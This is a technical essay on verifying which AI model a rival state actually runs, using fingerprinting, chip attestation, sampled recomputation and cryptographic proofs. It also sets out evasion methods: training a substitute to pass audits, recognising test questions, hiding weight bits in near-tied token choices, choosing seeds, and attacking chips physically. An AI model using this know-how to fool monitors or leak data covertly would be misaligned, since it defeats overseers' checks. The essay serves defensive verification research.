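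Chen had held back the other 12 pairs for a final test in August 2026. Only six could be scored, mostly because services limited the number of requests or left out the counts. Four of the six were same-family pairs, and the method recognised two of them. The sample was so small that its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent. A dishonest reseller could also defeat the method by reporting different counts.

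A developer can also prepare for later checks by watermarking the model before releasing it. *SAME* (2026) distinguishes marks in a model's text, marks in its weights, and trained responses to secret triggers. Researchers often call the trained responses fingerprints, but they are watermarks in the sense used here because they are added deliberately. For example, a model might always reply to a certain meaningless phrase with a certain word. Anyone who knows the secret and has ordinary access to the model can check for this response. *VertMark* (2026) describes writing such a trigger directly into the weights without further training.

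A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds by biasing the model's choice of tokens, and the owner, who keeps the pattern secret, can later detect it from samples of text alone. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without that software, so *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes training the pattern into the model itself. Later changes to the weights weaken the pattern. When the watermarked weights were merged with others at a ratio of 0.5, the paper's detector scored 0.87 and an earlier method scored 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

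A mark in the weights is easiest to read with access to the weights. In *SEAL* (2025), the owner feeds chosen inputs to the model, reads its internal values, and compares them with a secret string of bits. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark study in which methods that read the weights identified copied models almost perfectly, even without a watermark, while methods that used only answers were less reliable. The paper attributes the gap to the many steps inside a network that compress information, so an answer reveals relatively little about the weights. If A could read the weights, though, it would normally compare hashes. A weight fingerprint would help only if the hashes didn't match, to show whether the new file descends from M or is an unrelated model.

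### Conversations that pass between models

A model's fingerprint also depends on the text it is continuing. In November 2026, Tian showed in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model continuing a conversation begun by another model picks up some of the other's style. Tian trained a program to recognise models from their replies. The program detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 97 per cent of the time when it replaced Claude Sonnet from the start of a conversation, but only 72 per cent of the time when it took over after four turns written by Sonnet. Detection of Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, fell from 87 to 54 per cent. Retraining the program on conversations in which one model had taken over from another mainly improved detection of substitutes it had seen in training.

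A long conversation also changes the answers of a genuine model. Asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma-27B chose 3 in 94 per cent of new conversations and 7 in 77 per cent of long ones. An auditor who compared answers to such questions from long conversations with a reference from new ones would wrongly report a substitution every time for Gemma and 28 per cent of the time for Sonnet. The test from *Model Equality Testing*, used in the same way, wrongly rejected each of the nine genuine models Tian tried in 55 to 100 per cent of repetitions.

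Tian's remedy is to give the reference copy the same conversation. At each turn, the auditor sends the full history to the developer's official service several times and ranks the reseller's reply among the replies it gets back, much as Zhu and colleagues do. With four reference replies at each of four turns, the test wrongly flagged honest services 5.6 per cent of the time and detected 81 per cent of substitutions. It cost about $0.45 per conversation for Sonnet.

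A single reply provides much weaker evidence. If the auditor compares it with four reference replies, an honest reply will look the least typical of the five one time in five. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, the auditor can flag only a quarter of the cases in which the tested reply looks least typical, and so can catch at most 25 per cent of substitutions from one reply, even if the substitute's reply always stands out. With 19 reference replies the auditor can flag every such case, but a substitute's reply still has to look less typical than all 19 to be caught.

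### When the prover built the model and knows the test

The commercial methods work because the reseller did not make the model. The developer supplies the reference answers, either through its official service or by publishing the weights, and has no reason to help a reseller cheat. Resellers also tend to cheat in bulk, and many take little care to hide it. In the strait, B both built M and runs the service under test. If A asks B for reference answers as well as M's orders, B can use N to produce both, and they will match.

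A therefore needs a reference that B does not control. It could record M's answers to several thousand questions during the inspection, before B can swap the model. But B would probably see the questions, since the inspection would run on B's machines. B could then train N to give the recorded answers, or recognise the questions when A repeats them and pass them to M. Tian found that software can learn to recognise most published kinds of test question, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that developers can train a weaker model to pass a fingerprint audit. Even if B were honest, M's answers would drift from the recorded ones, because its memory grows with every encounter.

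Watermarks help A even less. A watermark shows who prepared a model, not which version is running, so B can put the same mark into N. A could ask to add a secret mark during the inspection, but B is unlikely to let a rival edit the weights of a system that commands its ships. If B did agree, it could compare the weights before and after the edit to find what had changed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outside evaluators could repeat their earlier tests through an API to check that the deployed model performs similarly. This would help catch changes made without intent to deceive, such as an engineer loading last month's version or a contractor rounding the weights to 4 bits to save money. The results for hidden system prompts suggest that such tests could also catch careless changes to the scaffold. If B wants to deceive the evaluators,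 however, a passed test is weak evidence, because B could have prepared for it.

A can do better by testing real orders that the ships have already received. It would give the same radar reports and memory to an inspected copy of M, running on hardware that both states trust, and rank each order among M's own answers. B could not treat test questions differently, because there would be none. This method depends on B's logs being complete and genuine, which A would have to establish by other means. Once the two states have M running on trusted hardware, they can compare more precisely by also fixing the random seed and checking each token.

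Even then, statistics cannot catch every substituted order. Suppose A accepts one false alarm in 1,000 orders. If M itself would give a certain order more than once in 1,000 cases, A cannot always flag that order, because honest use of M would then exceed the limit. So B could use N to choose among the orders that M might plausibly have given, and an aggressive N might often choose the harshest of them. But B could not safely issue an order that M would almost never give. This constrains B without requiring it to reveal M's weights.

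The false-alarm rate also needs to be far lower than the 5 per cent that is usual in research. A customer who wrongly suspects a reseller can switch to another, but a wrong accusation between states could end the agreement or start a confrontation. If A ran one test a day at 5 per cent, it would accuse an honest B about 18 times a year. At 0.1 per cent, it would do so about once every three years, but it would need many more orders to detect the same amount of cheating. A could also use the 5 per cent test to decide where to look, and accuse B only if a second test on fresh orders gives the same result.

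## Attestation by the chip: trusted execution environments

Tests of M's answers are weak evidence when B built M and can prepare for the tests. A could instead get evidence from the chips that run the model. Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they have loaded. Their makers designed this for cloud computing, where a customer processes private data on another company's machines and does not want to have to trust that company's staff. In the strait, B would be in the position of the untrusted staff.

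The feature relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that its operator is not meant to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists three protections: the hardware encrypts the area's memory, detects tampering with it, and signs a record of the software present at launch. Encryption matters to B because it would keep M's weights secret, while A mainly needs the signed record. Remote attestation is the process of producing this record and checking it from a distance.

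### From the secret key to the signed reply

For M, the process would have five steps:

1. *The key.* The maker fuses a secret signing key into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), no software ever gets to see the key in that company's AI chips. The maker also issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
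2. *The measurement.* As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running record. If *r* is the record so far and *c* is the next piece of software, the new record is H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software that starts later cannot remove an earlier entry. Once the serving software is running, it hashes M's weights as it loads them.
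3. *The challenge.* A sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. *The reply.* The chip signs the record, the hash of the weights and the nonce, using its secret key or another key that the secret key certifies.
5. *The check.* A traces the certificate back to the maker and checks the signature and the nonce. It then compares the record with that of the software it approved, and the hash with B's commitment to M.

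Without the nonce, B could save a genuine reply in January and send it again in June while running N. A also needs the certificate to know whose key signed the reply.

The software record matters because software produces the hash of the weights, and if B could write that software, B could make it report M's hash whatever model was loaded. The results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* concern the chip's driver and firmware, the low-level programs that run it, so A also needs evidence about the programs above them. A would have to read the serving software's source code and confirm that it compiles to exactly the program in the record. The same source code often compiles to slightly different programs, so confirming the match takes extra engineering.

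B would not have to repeat all five steps for every order. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes software that hashes the weights once at start-up and then signs later results with a key that the hardware has already attested. Each of M's orders could carry such a signature.

### Systems in use and what they cost

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, offers these protections on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and its newer Blackwell chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that an eight-chip Hopper server does not encrypt traffic between its chips, while Blackwell does. NVIDIA says that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, before the owner releases the key that decrypts the model, so it does not delay individual requests.

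The company advertises 98 per cent of normal speed. In its own tests, on a model with 397 billion weights, the protections reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran the same server with the protections on and off. When answering requests, well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed, and unmodified software lost 30 to 40 per cent. Training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent. Encrypted communication caused nearly all of the slowdown, and the arithmetic inside the chips hardly slowed. They did not test whether the protections are secure or how long attestation takes. Even the worst of these slowdowns would be a minor burden for a coastguard.

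Some services already attest to more than the weights. Microsoft publishes a policy for one of its Azure services that specifies the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A similar policy for M would cover much of the scaffold.

Apple uses attestation to protect its customers from Apple itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how an iPhone sends requests that are too demanding for it to Apple's servers, encrypted so that only servers whose measurements match a publicly logged software release can read them. Outsiders can inspect the software, and *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes rewards for finding flaws. Apple has since extended the system to machines in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent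 register of every machine there and, for components that could leak users' data, a requirement that attestation go back to at least two independent makers. A could use both the register and the two-maker requirement.

### Tying an inspection to a running model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the inspection itself. They assumed that the developer will not show the auditor its weights, the auditor will not show the developer its tests, and neither owns the machine.

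A protected environment starts from published software, creates a new pair of encryption keys and attests to the public key. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only this environment can read them. The software runs the tests in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the result. It then publishes a single score, with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

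Later, when a user sends a prompt, a protected environment loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the published one. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court to show that an audited model was driving. In the same way, A could trace each of M's orders back to the inspection. But A's experts, who examined M's weights directly, would instead have to write their methods as code, run it on weights they never see, and accept one summary result.

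The prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time meant using ordinary processors instead of AI chips. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits, produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the unrounded model produced 202 on an AI chip. For every 100,000 tokens, the protected version cost $5.80, the same processor cores without protection cost $2.61, and the AI chip cost $0.12. The paper reports overheads of 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but the second figure compares the AI chip with the unprotected processors. At the same prices, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on AI chips with built-in protections, and later measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that the overhead of running the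 model would be far lower than that.

The rounded model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the unrounded version, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. The design lets a developer have the rounded version audited and deploy the unrounded one, because a protected environment can do the rounding and sign a statement linking the two hashes. A should not accept this for M, because an audit of the rounded version gives only indirect evidence about the unrounded one. The design also starts each user's session with a blank memory, whereas M accumulates a record of past encounters. The software would have to load that record each time and include its hash in the signed statement.

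### What a valid reply proves

If the chip and its keys are sound, a valid reply proves that a genuine chip started the approved software, that this software loaded a file with M's hash, and that it was still able to reply when A's challenge arrived. This is much stronger evidence than any test of the model's answers. To substitute N for M, B would have to defeat the hardware or find a flaw in the software, not just load a different file.

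The reply does not show everything that has happened since the machine started. An attacker who takes over the operating system after launch could alter programs or settings, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a post she wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a research design that also measures AI programs while they run. A could reduce the risk by requiring frequent restarts, each followed by a new challenge.

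The reply also covers only what the software's designers chose to measure. Gloria Z thinks omissions from the measurements may be the most likely cause of failure, and reports that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. If M's system prompt were in a settings file that wasn't measured, B could rewrite it and every reply would still be valid.

Attestation also does not cover a parallel system. An operator can start a second protected environment on the same machine and load a different model into it, while the first continues to give correct replies. Even a small undeclared share of a large data centre can do a lot of computation. Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of a site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

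A valid reply also doesn't show that anyone acts on M's orders, so attestation cannot expose a decoy deployment. B could program the ships' computers to reject orders without M's signature, and A could inspect that software too. But a captain can take an order by radio and steer the ship by hand.

A failed check does not prove cheating. NVIDIA has warned that its repairs to faulty memory on some Hopper chips changed their measurements, so genuine chips could fail attestation. A check can also return no result because of an outage. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service to check a machine that contains an NVIDIA chip, Intel's service relies on NVIDIA's service for part of the check and returns no result if NVIDIA's is down. The treaty would need a procedure for investigating such failures before A accuses B of cheating.

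### When the prover owns the building

In 2025, security researchers with physical access to the machines defeated such protections. Chipmakers have generally concentrated on software attacks. In a white paper that NVIDIA updated in August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks" but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, because the cloud company locks and films its server rooms and would lose business if an employee tampered with the machines. In the strait, B owns the locks and the cameras, and the people who would tamper work for B. They could practise for months on identical chips in a laboratory and ruin as many as they liked. Gloria Z concludes that a treaty has to count physical attacks among the threats, even though they matter less in ordinary business.

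Defeating one chip might be enough, because anyone who obtains a valid signing key can sign any record with it, without running the model or even having the chip. B could then run N on every server while A received valid replies about M. A can make this harder by registering each chip before the agreement starts, as Apple does with its machines in Google's data centres, and accepting replies only from registered chips. A would then reject replies signed with a key from a chip that B bought elsewhere. Inspectors could also seal the servers and take away a few at random for examination. B would then have to tamper with a registered chip without leaving a trace, which might well deter a covert adversary but not a state ready to break the agreement openly.

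### Who holds the signing keys

A believes a valid reply only because the maker has certified the key that signed it. Whoever controls the maker's certificates can create a key for a chip that does not exist and sign anything with it. NVIDIA's documentation for its network switches describes a chain of certificates that starts with an authority run by the company, continues through one kept at its headquarters, and ends with one for each factory. For another security component, NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in these servers, hold the equivalent keys for their own products, and all three companies are American.

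Attestation therefore works differently depending on which state is the verifier. If China were checking an American model, it would have to trust that no one in the American government could persuade, order or trick these companies into certifying a false key, which China would have no way to detect. If the United States were checking a Chinese model, it could trust the certificates more and worry mainly about tampering. But China would then be commanding its ships with chips designed in the United States, and might fear a hidden way to disable the chips or copy M's weights.

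Outsiders cannot settle these doubts by studying the chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct NVIDIA's system from scattered information and experiments, and filled some of the gaps with informed guesses. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) argues that attestation only replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip maker's keys, firmware and resistance to leaks. It also says the method does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, though Gloria Z notes that Google's private AI design mentions protection for its chips. Some designs need no trusted chip. The best known use mathematical proofs, which are still far too slow for large models.

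### Guarantees built into the hardware

One proposal is to fit each AI chip with a separate security device whose design anyone can examine. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Each device, which they call a flexHEG, has a guarantee processor that checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering.

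The rule for M might be that the chip runs only weights whose hash both states have approved. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data passing to and from the AI chip, so it could detect a second model running beside M, which ordinary attestation would miss. B could not relax the rule alone, because updates need the approval of parties named in advance.

The enclosure might only show that someone has opened it, which is enough to deter a covert adversary as long as inspectors visit. Or it might permanently disable the chip if opened, which would also stop a state that no longer cared about getting caught.

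Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build by 2030. By their estimates, that is unlikely for devices built into new chips. They allow one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace old ones at the frontier of AI development. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, they would finish between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding devices to existing chips, perhaps by replacing the network card, would be quicker, but an attacker could separate them from the chip more easily. New firmware would be quickest, but it relies on the limited security that the chips already have. The report lists the enclosure and the guarantee processor as research projects still to be done.

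A may not need to wait for the whole process. The older chips have to disappear only if A wants to rule out a parallel system. To check M, the two states need only a few servers with the devices attached, which they could build by hand.

The more serious objection is that neither rival would trust a device the other had made. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that commercial security chips would be good enough, because companies design them for lower stakes and rush them to market. Publishing the design might not resolve the distrust either. They point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards in ways that were hard to see in the published designs.

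Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to hide a flaw. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Either state could then trust the result as long as its own processor was sound. Both would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one state's enclosure inside the other's. They guess that the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

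Even if a device's design is sound, a factory could alter some of the devices it makes. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were altered, such a sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That might deter a state that needed thousands of altered chips to train a powerful model. But a state might need only ten to substitute N for M, and the chance of detecting one would then be 1 per cent. For the few servers that run M, inspectors should examine every device they can without destroying it, and choose at random which ones go into service.

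Using components from both states also creates a new risk for B, because a device that hashes M's weights has to read them, and A would have built part of it. Schnabl and colleagues noted the same problem with running an audit on several makers' hardware. The parties can rely on whichever attestation they trust, but one compromised environment is enough to leak the model. Because B controls the building, it can cut the device off from every outside network and pass A only the short signed reply.

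## Recomputing a sample of outputs: the DiFR experiments

With attestation, A has to trust whoever made the chip. With recomputation, A instead has to trust a log of M's inputs and orders, and a computer that reruns the inspected weights on those inputs. If the verifier compares the orders only statistically, B can still use N to pick among those that M might plausibly have given. Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR ("divergence from reference"), removes most of that freedom by also fixing the random seed, the number from which software derives its random choices.

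### The seed and the gap

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, makes its random choice of each token by the Gumbel-max rule. For each token *i* it draws a number *g*ᵢ and picks the token with the largest total

ℓᵢ + *Tg*ᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token and *T* is the temperature. Each *g*ᵢ equals −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. With this formula, the rule picks every token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The software computes every *u* from the seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the same numbers.

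Suppose M has written "Patrol 4 should" and has three tokens to choose from, at a temperature of 1:

| Token | M's score | Chance without the seed | Number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 2.00 | 56% | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| warn | 1.50 | 34% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| board | 0.20 | 9% | 0.37 | 0.57 |

If N wrote the order and the logged word is "board", a test that ignores the seed gives little evidence that M didn't write it, because M would write "board" about one time in 11. A verifier with the seed can see that M would have written "warn".

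Because of rounding, the verifier's computer will get slightly different scores, say 1.99, 1.51 and 0.20. The totals become 1.80, 3.01 and 0.57, and "warn" still wins. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the logged token falls short of the verifier's own choice:

gap = (ℓᵥ + *Tg*ᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + *Tg*꜀),

where *v* is the verifier's choice and *c* is the token in the log. The gap is 0 for "warn" and 2.44 for "board".

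Rounding changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so the gap it causes is tiny. If the seed had given "hold" the number 1.005, B's chip would have computed 3.005 for "hold" and 3.00 for "warn", and written "hold". The verifier's chip would have computed 2.995 and 3.01 and chosen "warn", with a gap of only 0.015. If no score differs by more than ε between the two machines, the gap in an honest run cannot exceed 2ε. The exception is when a filter discards unlikely tokens before the choice. A token near the cut-off may be kept on one chip and discarded on the other, which makes the gap infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap the gap, average it over many tokens, and compare the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

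The verifier feeds the input and the logged order to the model together, and one pass gives the scores at every position without writing the order again. The model scores each token given the logged text before it, so an early mismatch doesn't distort the comparison of later tokens. Chips also process text this way three to five times faster than they write it.

### Which faults the test caught

Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some parts of its network for each token. They generated up to 512 tokens in reply to each of 2,000 prompts, first on honest set-ups that differed in the type or number of chips, then with one deliberate fault at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The scores count only thresholds that flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches. A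 score of 1 means the test separated faulty batches from honest ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

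The headline claim is that DiFR detects 4-bit rounding with a value above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That value is calculated without a limit on false alarms. With the 1 per cent limit, the value at 300 tokens is 0.977.

The test missed the change in temperature because the team had counted two types of chip as honest, and the ordinary differences between them hid the change. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault on all three models. Among the tokens that the filters kept, only about one honest token in 10,000 had a gap above 0.91 when the chips matched, while one in 1,000 had a gap above 4.02 on an older type of chip. The "board" in the example, with a gap of 2.44, would therefore stand out on matching chips but not on the older type.

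Averaging can also hide a rare fault. In one test, the software chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. The average gap missed this fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the largest gaps caught it within 10,000 tokens. If N changed a single decisive word in an order, A would likewise have to look at the largest gap. The experiments did not include a wholly different model, but such a model would normally disagree with M more often than a rounded copy does.

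A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider records some of the model's internal values for each token, compresses them, and sends them to the verifier, which compares them with its own. Four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit rounding perfectly at the 1 per cent limit. But matching values show only that M processed the text, not that M wrote it. B could have N write the order, run the finished order through M, and send the correct values. B would accept the expense of running both models because it wants to change the orders, whereas a company cheating to save money would have no reason to do this, since it would still have to run the expensive model.

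### Hidden messages and the one-terabyte model

The same check can limit how much information someone hides in a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an intruder who has taken over a company's server and wants to steal the weights. The intruder makes the server encode the weights in its choice of tokens, and an accomplice reconstructs them from the answers. The defence is to rerun a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted server.

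A position where the verifier would accept only one token cannot carry a hidden message, and a position where it would accept two can carry one bit. Without any check, each token could carry about 16 bits, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the capacity for hidden messages to under 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long.

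Rinberg and colleagues say that the check raises the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to over 200, for a server that sends out "1000Gb" a day. That is correct if "Gb" means gigabytes. But it normally means gigabits, in which case the theft would take eight days without the check and 1,600 with it. They probably meant gigabytes, because elsewhere they assume one terabyte of text a day. They also give the false-alarm rate as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² per cent in another. On 100,000 honest tokens, the first rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 tokens and the second about ten.

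This limit also restricts how much B can influence M's orders. At 16 bits a token, 0.5 per cent of a 300-token order is 24 bits, enough in the worst case to select one of almost 17 million versions. Nearly all of these versions would differ only where two totals were nearly equal, so B could turn "hold" into "board" only if the seed happened to make the totals for those two tokens close.

However, B must not choose the seed. If M writes "board" one time in 11, B could try seeds until M writes it, and the order would pass every check. Rinberg and colleagues recommend computing the random numbers from a secret key that the server does not hold. In the strictest version, a trusted device, which A could supply, releases the numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one. The method also needs a sample that B cannot predict and a complete log of inputs and orders,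 which A might get by capturing all the traffic in and out of the building.

### A test that the verifier can read after every answer

If A tested M's orders every day with the same threshold, it would eventually accuse an honest B. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a test that keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit for as long as the monitoring lasts.

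The verifier keeps a running number, the evidence, that starts at 1. After each answer, it checks for a mismatch at points where the seed left the two leading tokens well apart, because rounding seldom causes mismatches there. Let *q* be a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and let λ be a number the verifier sets using only earlier answers. The verifier multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(1 − *q*) if it finds a mismatch and by 1 − λ*q* if it does not.

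With a *q* of 0.2 and a λ of 2, the two factors are 2.6 and 0.6. For an honest server they average 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. By a theorem from 1939, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is therefore at most one in 200. If every answer contains a mismatch, the evidence passes 200 after six answers. The actual test averages seven such evidence values, each with a different definition of "well apart". Allowing another 0.5 per cent for errors in estimating *q* brings the overall limit on the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent.

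Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models with two kinds of attacker. The first did not know the seed. The test caught this attacker every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never flagged honest answers. They also tried using the classification rule from Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that went off at the first token classified as dangerous. It missed this attacker completely and went off on at least 98 per cent of honest streams. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the results for individual tokens, so this was one possible use of their rule.

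The second attacker knew the seed and changed tokens only where the two highest totals were nearly equal. On the two conventional models, the test caught this reliably when the attacker hid information at the highest rates, but not at the lowest. On the two mixture-of-experts models, the test almost always failed. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none of the attacks within 250 answers, even at the highest rate of 0.03 bits a token. At that rate, an attacker could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 30 answers. Honest replays of the mixture-of-experts models differed from the original output on about 1.7 per cent of tokens, against 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for the others, which made the attacker's changes harder to tell from ordinary mismatches. The experiment covered too few models to show that the mixture-of-experts design was the cause.

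Such a leak would worry B, which wants to protect M's weights, more than it would worry A. The problem for A is that the guarantee holds only while the inputs resemble those the verifier used to estimate *q*. In a crisis, M would receive unusual radar reports, and A would need new estimates just when a false alarm would be most dangerous. The 1,000 streams in each test were also reshuffled from the same 250 answers, so they provide little evidence about how the rates would vary between installations.

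### How many answers to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the orders is false, and that A checks *k* of them at random and always recognises a false one. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, and A catches at least one false order with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If M issues 10,000 orders in a year and N wrote 100 of them, *f* is 0.01. Checking 460 orders gives 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or a 99 per cent chance of detection. If N wrote only one order, A would have to check 9,900 of the 10,000 for the same chance.

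If a check recognises a false order only with probability *d*, *f* becomes *df* in the formula. If *d* is one half, A would need about 920 checks instead of 460. If checks also wrongly flag one in 1,000 honest orders, 460 checks of honest orders have a 37 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

There may be only one order that matters, so A should recheck every order. Replaying text is several times faster than writing it, so rechecking would take a fraction of the computing power that M uses.

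### Proofs instead of a second computer

With a zero-knowledge proof, A would not need a rechecking computer. B would commit to M's weights. For any order A picked, B would then produce a short mathematical proof that those weights, with the logged input and seed, yield that order. A could check the proof in seconds without learning anything about the weights. According to *NanoZK* (2026), such a proof can also hide the model's intermediate values from the verifier and, optionally, the input. Hiding the input would suit B, because its radar reports reveal what its sensors can see.

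To make a proof, B's computer turns the computation into a long list of equations, commits to the values that appear in them, and answers random challenges that a false computation would almost certainly fail. In the *FlashProve-Next* design, the proof includes a check of 123 randomly chosen columns of an encoded copy of the weights. If B had used other weights, each column would pass with a probability of at most 0.55, so the chance that all 123 pass would be at most 0.55¹²³, or about one in 10³². This is the sampling formula with *f* at least 0.45, because the encoding spreads any change in the weights widely.

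The proof has to refer to weights that A has inspected. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that many published systems prove only that some secret set of weights would give the output. B could meet that requirement with made-up weights that take almost no computation. A would therefore have to check during the inspection that B had computed its commitment from M's file.

The obstacle is how much computation the proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. If the ordinary computation takes a fiftieth of a second, proving it takes about 19,000 times as long. The paper proposes a protocol that needs only milliseconds, but its proofs are about ten times larger or more, and it relies on an experimental finding about how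 models differ, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography. In another 2026 measurement, on very small models, the overhead of proving a single token was over a million times the ordinary computation.

Experts and non-experts disagreed that year about whether a million-fold overhead is too much. The person who measured it, a self-described non-expert, argued that B need not prove everything. If a data centre set aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion, chosen at random after the fact. A cheat could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught, which amounts to a few gigabytes of hidden messages. Specialists in these proofs objected that each token depends on all the text before it, so 10,000 tokens of earlier text would raise the overhead another 10,000-fold.

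The reply was that B could publish hashes of the model's stored intermediate results and prove only the last step from them. But each false step could then leak about 30 kilobytes instead of one token, so the expected leak would grow from gigabytes to tens of terabytes. New methods may reduce the computation needed to prove long texts.

Even one false order in a billion tokens is too many for M, so the time needed to prove one disputed order matters most. If computing a token takes a fiftieth of a second and proving it takes a million times as long, a 300-token order would take 69 days to prove on one chip, or less than a day on 100 chips if they could work on different tokens at once. That would be acceptable after an incident at sea. If the objection is right and the overhead is 10,000 times higher, the 100 chips would need 19 years.

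Proving only parts of the computation saves less than it seems. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that splits the work into pieces, commits to the boundaries between them, and proves a random few. On a small model, proving five random pieces out of 45 took 22 per cent as long as proving everything, but a single false piece would have gone undetected eight times out of nine. The equations may also contain mistakes, and such mistakes have let provers prove false statements in the past.

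### The price of determinism and of a second copy

If B runs M on fixed chips with software that adds in a fixed order, A can check for exact equality instead of using gaps and averages. By August 2026, people working on verification were reporting that such software added an overhead of about 5 per cent in Thinking Machines Lab's own training runs, compared with 60 per cent in the company's earlier speed test. The Chinese company DeepSeek had described its overhead as minimal. Both companies have strong engineers, and these reports concern training more than answering requests.

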